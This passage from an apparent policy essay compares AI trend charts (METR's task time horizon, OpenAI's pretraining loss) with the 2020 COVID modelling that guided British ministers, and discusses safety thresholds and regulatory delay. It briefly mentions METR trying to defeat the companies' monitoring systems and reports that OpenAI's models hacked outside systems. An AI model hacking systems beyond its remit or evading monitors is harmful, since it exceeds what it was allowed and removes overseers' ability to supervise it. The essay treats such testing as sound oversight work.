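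Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure; METR did not measure it. Real workloads also include requests that nobody could fulfil, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The gap is therefore a serious problem for anyone who reads the chart as a measure of all work, but less of one for METR. It also matters less than the growth rate. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, the 133-fold gap would amount to a lag of about two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, and if that continues, the lag will keep growing.

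### A second trend, in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of trend. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The model's pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

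OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and by 14% a year in the second.

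A loss figure does not show what a model can do. Developers later improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and loss does not measure that improvement. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who followed only a chart of loss would have missed most of the progress in that period.

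The sharp bend may also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but cannot rule it out because OpenAI's sample was small. Broader capability indices show no such bend. METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which might explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as only a hypothesis.

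### What makes the curves bend

British modellers in March 2020 disagreed about the doubling time but agreed about why infections were doubling, whereas AI forecasters have no shared explanation for the growth they chart. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

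The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with AI research. Since agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's, nostalgebraist asks whether both companies got the same one-off boost from reasoning at different times.

If AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and the curve should keep steepening next year. If AI has given development a one-off boost, the trend should be faster but steady. A METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports, but the published version is heavily redacted. Critics of Report 9 waited about a month for a version of its code, while nobody has said when the METR redactions will be lifted.

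A ceiling on the AI trend would be even harder to estimate. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because it sees no slowdown in the data, and without one, small differences in the early points produce very different ceilings. IHME had the same difficulty with the peak of American deaths, but it could base the timing on Wuhan's epidemic, whereas AI development has no completed case to use.

### What governments have done with the charts

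Governments have seen such trends. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written for governments by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that coding agents could reliably do tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, though it does not recommend policies. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, argues that those with time for only one indicator should probably choose METR's.

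METR also has some access to officials. It says it works with the AI Security Institute, advises the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency. In a progress report, METR (2025) said it planned to assess regularly whether the industry as a whole poses a near-term risk of losing control of AI.

It is hard to find a decision that followed from the AI trend charts. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules for leading developers, and METR's *Notes* list a guide to them. But the best-known numerical triggers in these rules are amounts of computation used in training, 10²⁶ operations in California's law and 10²⁵ in the European one. Legislators chose a quantity that is easy to count before training starts, but it may already be a poor guide. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that a large part of the acceleration in AI research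 comes from using computation more efficiently, which a threshold on the amount of computation does not measure.

The most prominent American step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came after visible AI safety failures. Trump and six companies signed the one-page pact on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and company board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far and mentions no trend chart. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

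This looks a little like the end of March 2020, when Trump talked about body bags in Queens, but the measures are weaker. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it is closer in strength to Johnson's advice for people with a cough than to a lockdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

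### How the charts differ from Report 9

The table compares the two AI trends with what British ministers had by the middle of March 2020.

| | Report 9 | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Deaths and hospital patients | None; human hours per task | None; error in predicting text |
| Capacity line | About 5,000 intensive care beds | None | Proposed limits, with no agreed values |
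| Curves with and without action | Yes, for each package of measures | No | No |
| Cause of growth | Infection from person to person | Disputed | Disputed since early 2026 |
| Route to ministers | SPI-M-O, SAGE and two chief advisers | Partnerships with government institutes | A company's blog post |
| Confirmation elsewhere | Hospitals in Lombardy | Hacking by AI models, but no disaster on that scale | None |
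| Ready policy | Restrictions already in force in Italy | Audits and reporting; no tested way to slow the trend | Voluntary limits on training |

The biggest handicap of AI trend charts may be that they don't show how the trend would change if governments acted. Woolhouse's January 2020 estimate was expressed in terms of harm, and officials still treated it as something to prepare for. Report 9 added lower curves, each for measures a minister could order. METR's chart has only one line. A minister who accepts it completely still can't tell whether audits, licensing or a limit on training would change its slope, or what any of them would cost.

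AI has no good counterpart to Italy either. Italian hospitals showed what Britain's would look like in about two weeks, because the same virus was spreading in a similar country whose epidemic was further along. All countries get the leading AI models at about the same time. The nearest equivalent to a country that is ahead is the inside of an AI company, where staff use new models before anyone else does. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic are therefore a loss, and the internal figures from OpenAI and Google that Naam used are valuable, whatever one makes of the conclusions.

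One advantage of the AI charts is that anyone can check METR's extrapolation within months, as Cotra did. Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths can never be checked against an actual death toll, because it assumed no action and the government did act.

### Safety thresholds as a capacity line

In the 2020 charts, the point where the rising curve crossed the capacity line set a deadline for action. AI companies' safety frameworks set similar thresholds by naming capabilities at which the companies promise stronger safeguards or, in some cases, a halt.

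Most AI companies' capability thresholds would not work as a line on a trend chart. The hospital charts of March 2020 could show capacity as a line because demand and capacity were both measured in beds. A typical AI threshold describes what a model could help someone do, such as build a biological weapon, and nobody knows what time horizon that corresponds to. A company can also rewrite its own threshold, whereas the 5,000-bed limit Vallance faced was physical. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks more than once.

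A threshold in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 comes closer. It classed AI self-improvement as "Critical" if, among other things, it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept doing so for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a factor of two, is in nearly the same unit. In principle, somebody could plot each company's speed-up against a line at five, but they would need data that the companies mostly keep private and a reason to set the danger threshold at five rather than four.

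Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed another version, in which companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. In this version, the capacity that might be overwhelmed is people's ability to supervise AI, rather than intensive care as in 2020. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he hopes the field can agree on such limits.

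In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, one of which is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that a company held at a fixed loss would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which brings its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into tokens differently, so their loss scores are hard to compare. Hospitals had no comparable incentive to make the number of patients look smaller while the epidemic grew.

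The other half of the proposal, a measure of supervision, is less developed. METR has tested the monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic by trying to defeat them. Ferguson put roughly the same question to the health service on 13 March, and an answer of "No" would be just as useful here. But there is not yet a number, comparable to a count of hospital beds, for how capable a model the current systems can safely supervise.

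### What a delay costs

In March 2020, infections were doubling every three and a half days, so a week's delay made the epidemic four times as large. Parliaments work more slowly, and if a law takes a year while AI models' time horizon (the length of the tasks they can complete) doubles every four months, the law will apply to models that can complete tasks eight times as long as its drafters had in mind. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is 10, and with the average doubling time since 2019, it is less than 4.

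In an epidemic, deaths rise roughly in proportion to infections. If 0.9% of infected people die, four times the infections mean four times the deaths, and more once the hospitals are full. Task length has no such relationship to harm, so although the two delays look alike, an eightfold increase in task length does not mean eight times the harm.

The table shows how uneven the effect is under the logistic curve when a model's 50% horizon rises from 5 hours to 40, with β at 0.6, as before.

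| Human time for the task | Success with a 5-hour horizon | Success with a 40-hour horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 88% | 98% | 1.1 times |
| 20 hours | 23% | 65% | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 hours | 1.0% | 5.8% | 5.8 times |

With this value of β, the success rate on a task of any length can rise at most about sixfold. The older model could already carry out a cyberattack that needs half an hour of expert work, so the extra year changes little there, but it matters a great deal for a 20-hour attack. The last row is far beyond anything METR has tested, so its percentages are only illustrative.

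Success rates also don't determine how much harm follows. Attackers can try many times, so even a 1% success rate is dangerous if failed attempts have no consequences for them. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. The total damage depends on how many people have access, what they want and how well their targets are protected, and the chart shows none of this. Harm could therefore grow much less than eightfold in a year, or much more if models gain the last ability that an attacker was missing.

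In one respect, a delay in regulating AI is easier to make up for than a delay in responding to the epidemic. By 23 March 2020, nobody could undo the previous week's infections, and many of the deaths they would cause were already unavoidable. An AI law passed a year late can still restrict the models then in use. Delay is harder to make up for when a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, because no government can recall every copy.

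### Whether to expect such charts to move governments

There are some reasons for optimism. AI trends have been a better guide than most experts' intuition, and a doubling time of four months allows several rounds of checking before a decision, which SAGE did not have time for. Government institutes now run their own tests of AI models. Some AI companies are also asking for common limits, whereas no trade association of pub owners did so in 2020.

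The same curve also appeals to many of the people who would have to act on it, whereas nobody in March 2020 wanted more infections. Cotra sees a steep line on METR's chart as a warning, but an investor sees a reason to buy shares. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A leader with that aim can accept every point on the chart and conclude that the country should develop AI faster. Report 9's projections were much harder to welcome, because the vertical axis counted people who needed intensive care.

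Charts of AI progress can also be out of date. METR does not measure every leading model, and with a four-month doubling time, a six-month-old chart understates the frontier by a factor of nearly three. The British slides of October 2020 lost credibility because one curve was three weeks old. An old AI chart is more likely to err in the other direction, making models look weaker than they are, but a minister will have the same trouble defending it if opponents can show that the figures are out of date.

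A chart is therefore unlikely to make a government act before something has gone wrong. It might have more influence afterwards, when the government is choosing measures, as Imperial's results did in France once Italian hospitals were failing. But someone would have to project the curve under each measure, and so far the AI charts show only what happens if the trend continues.
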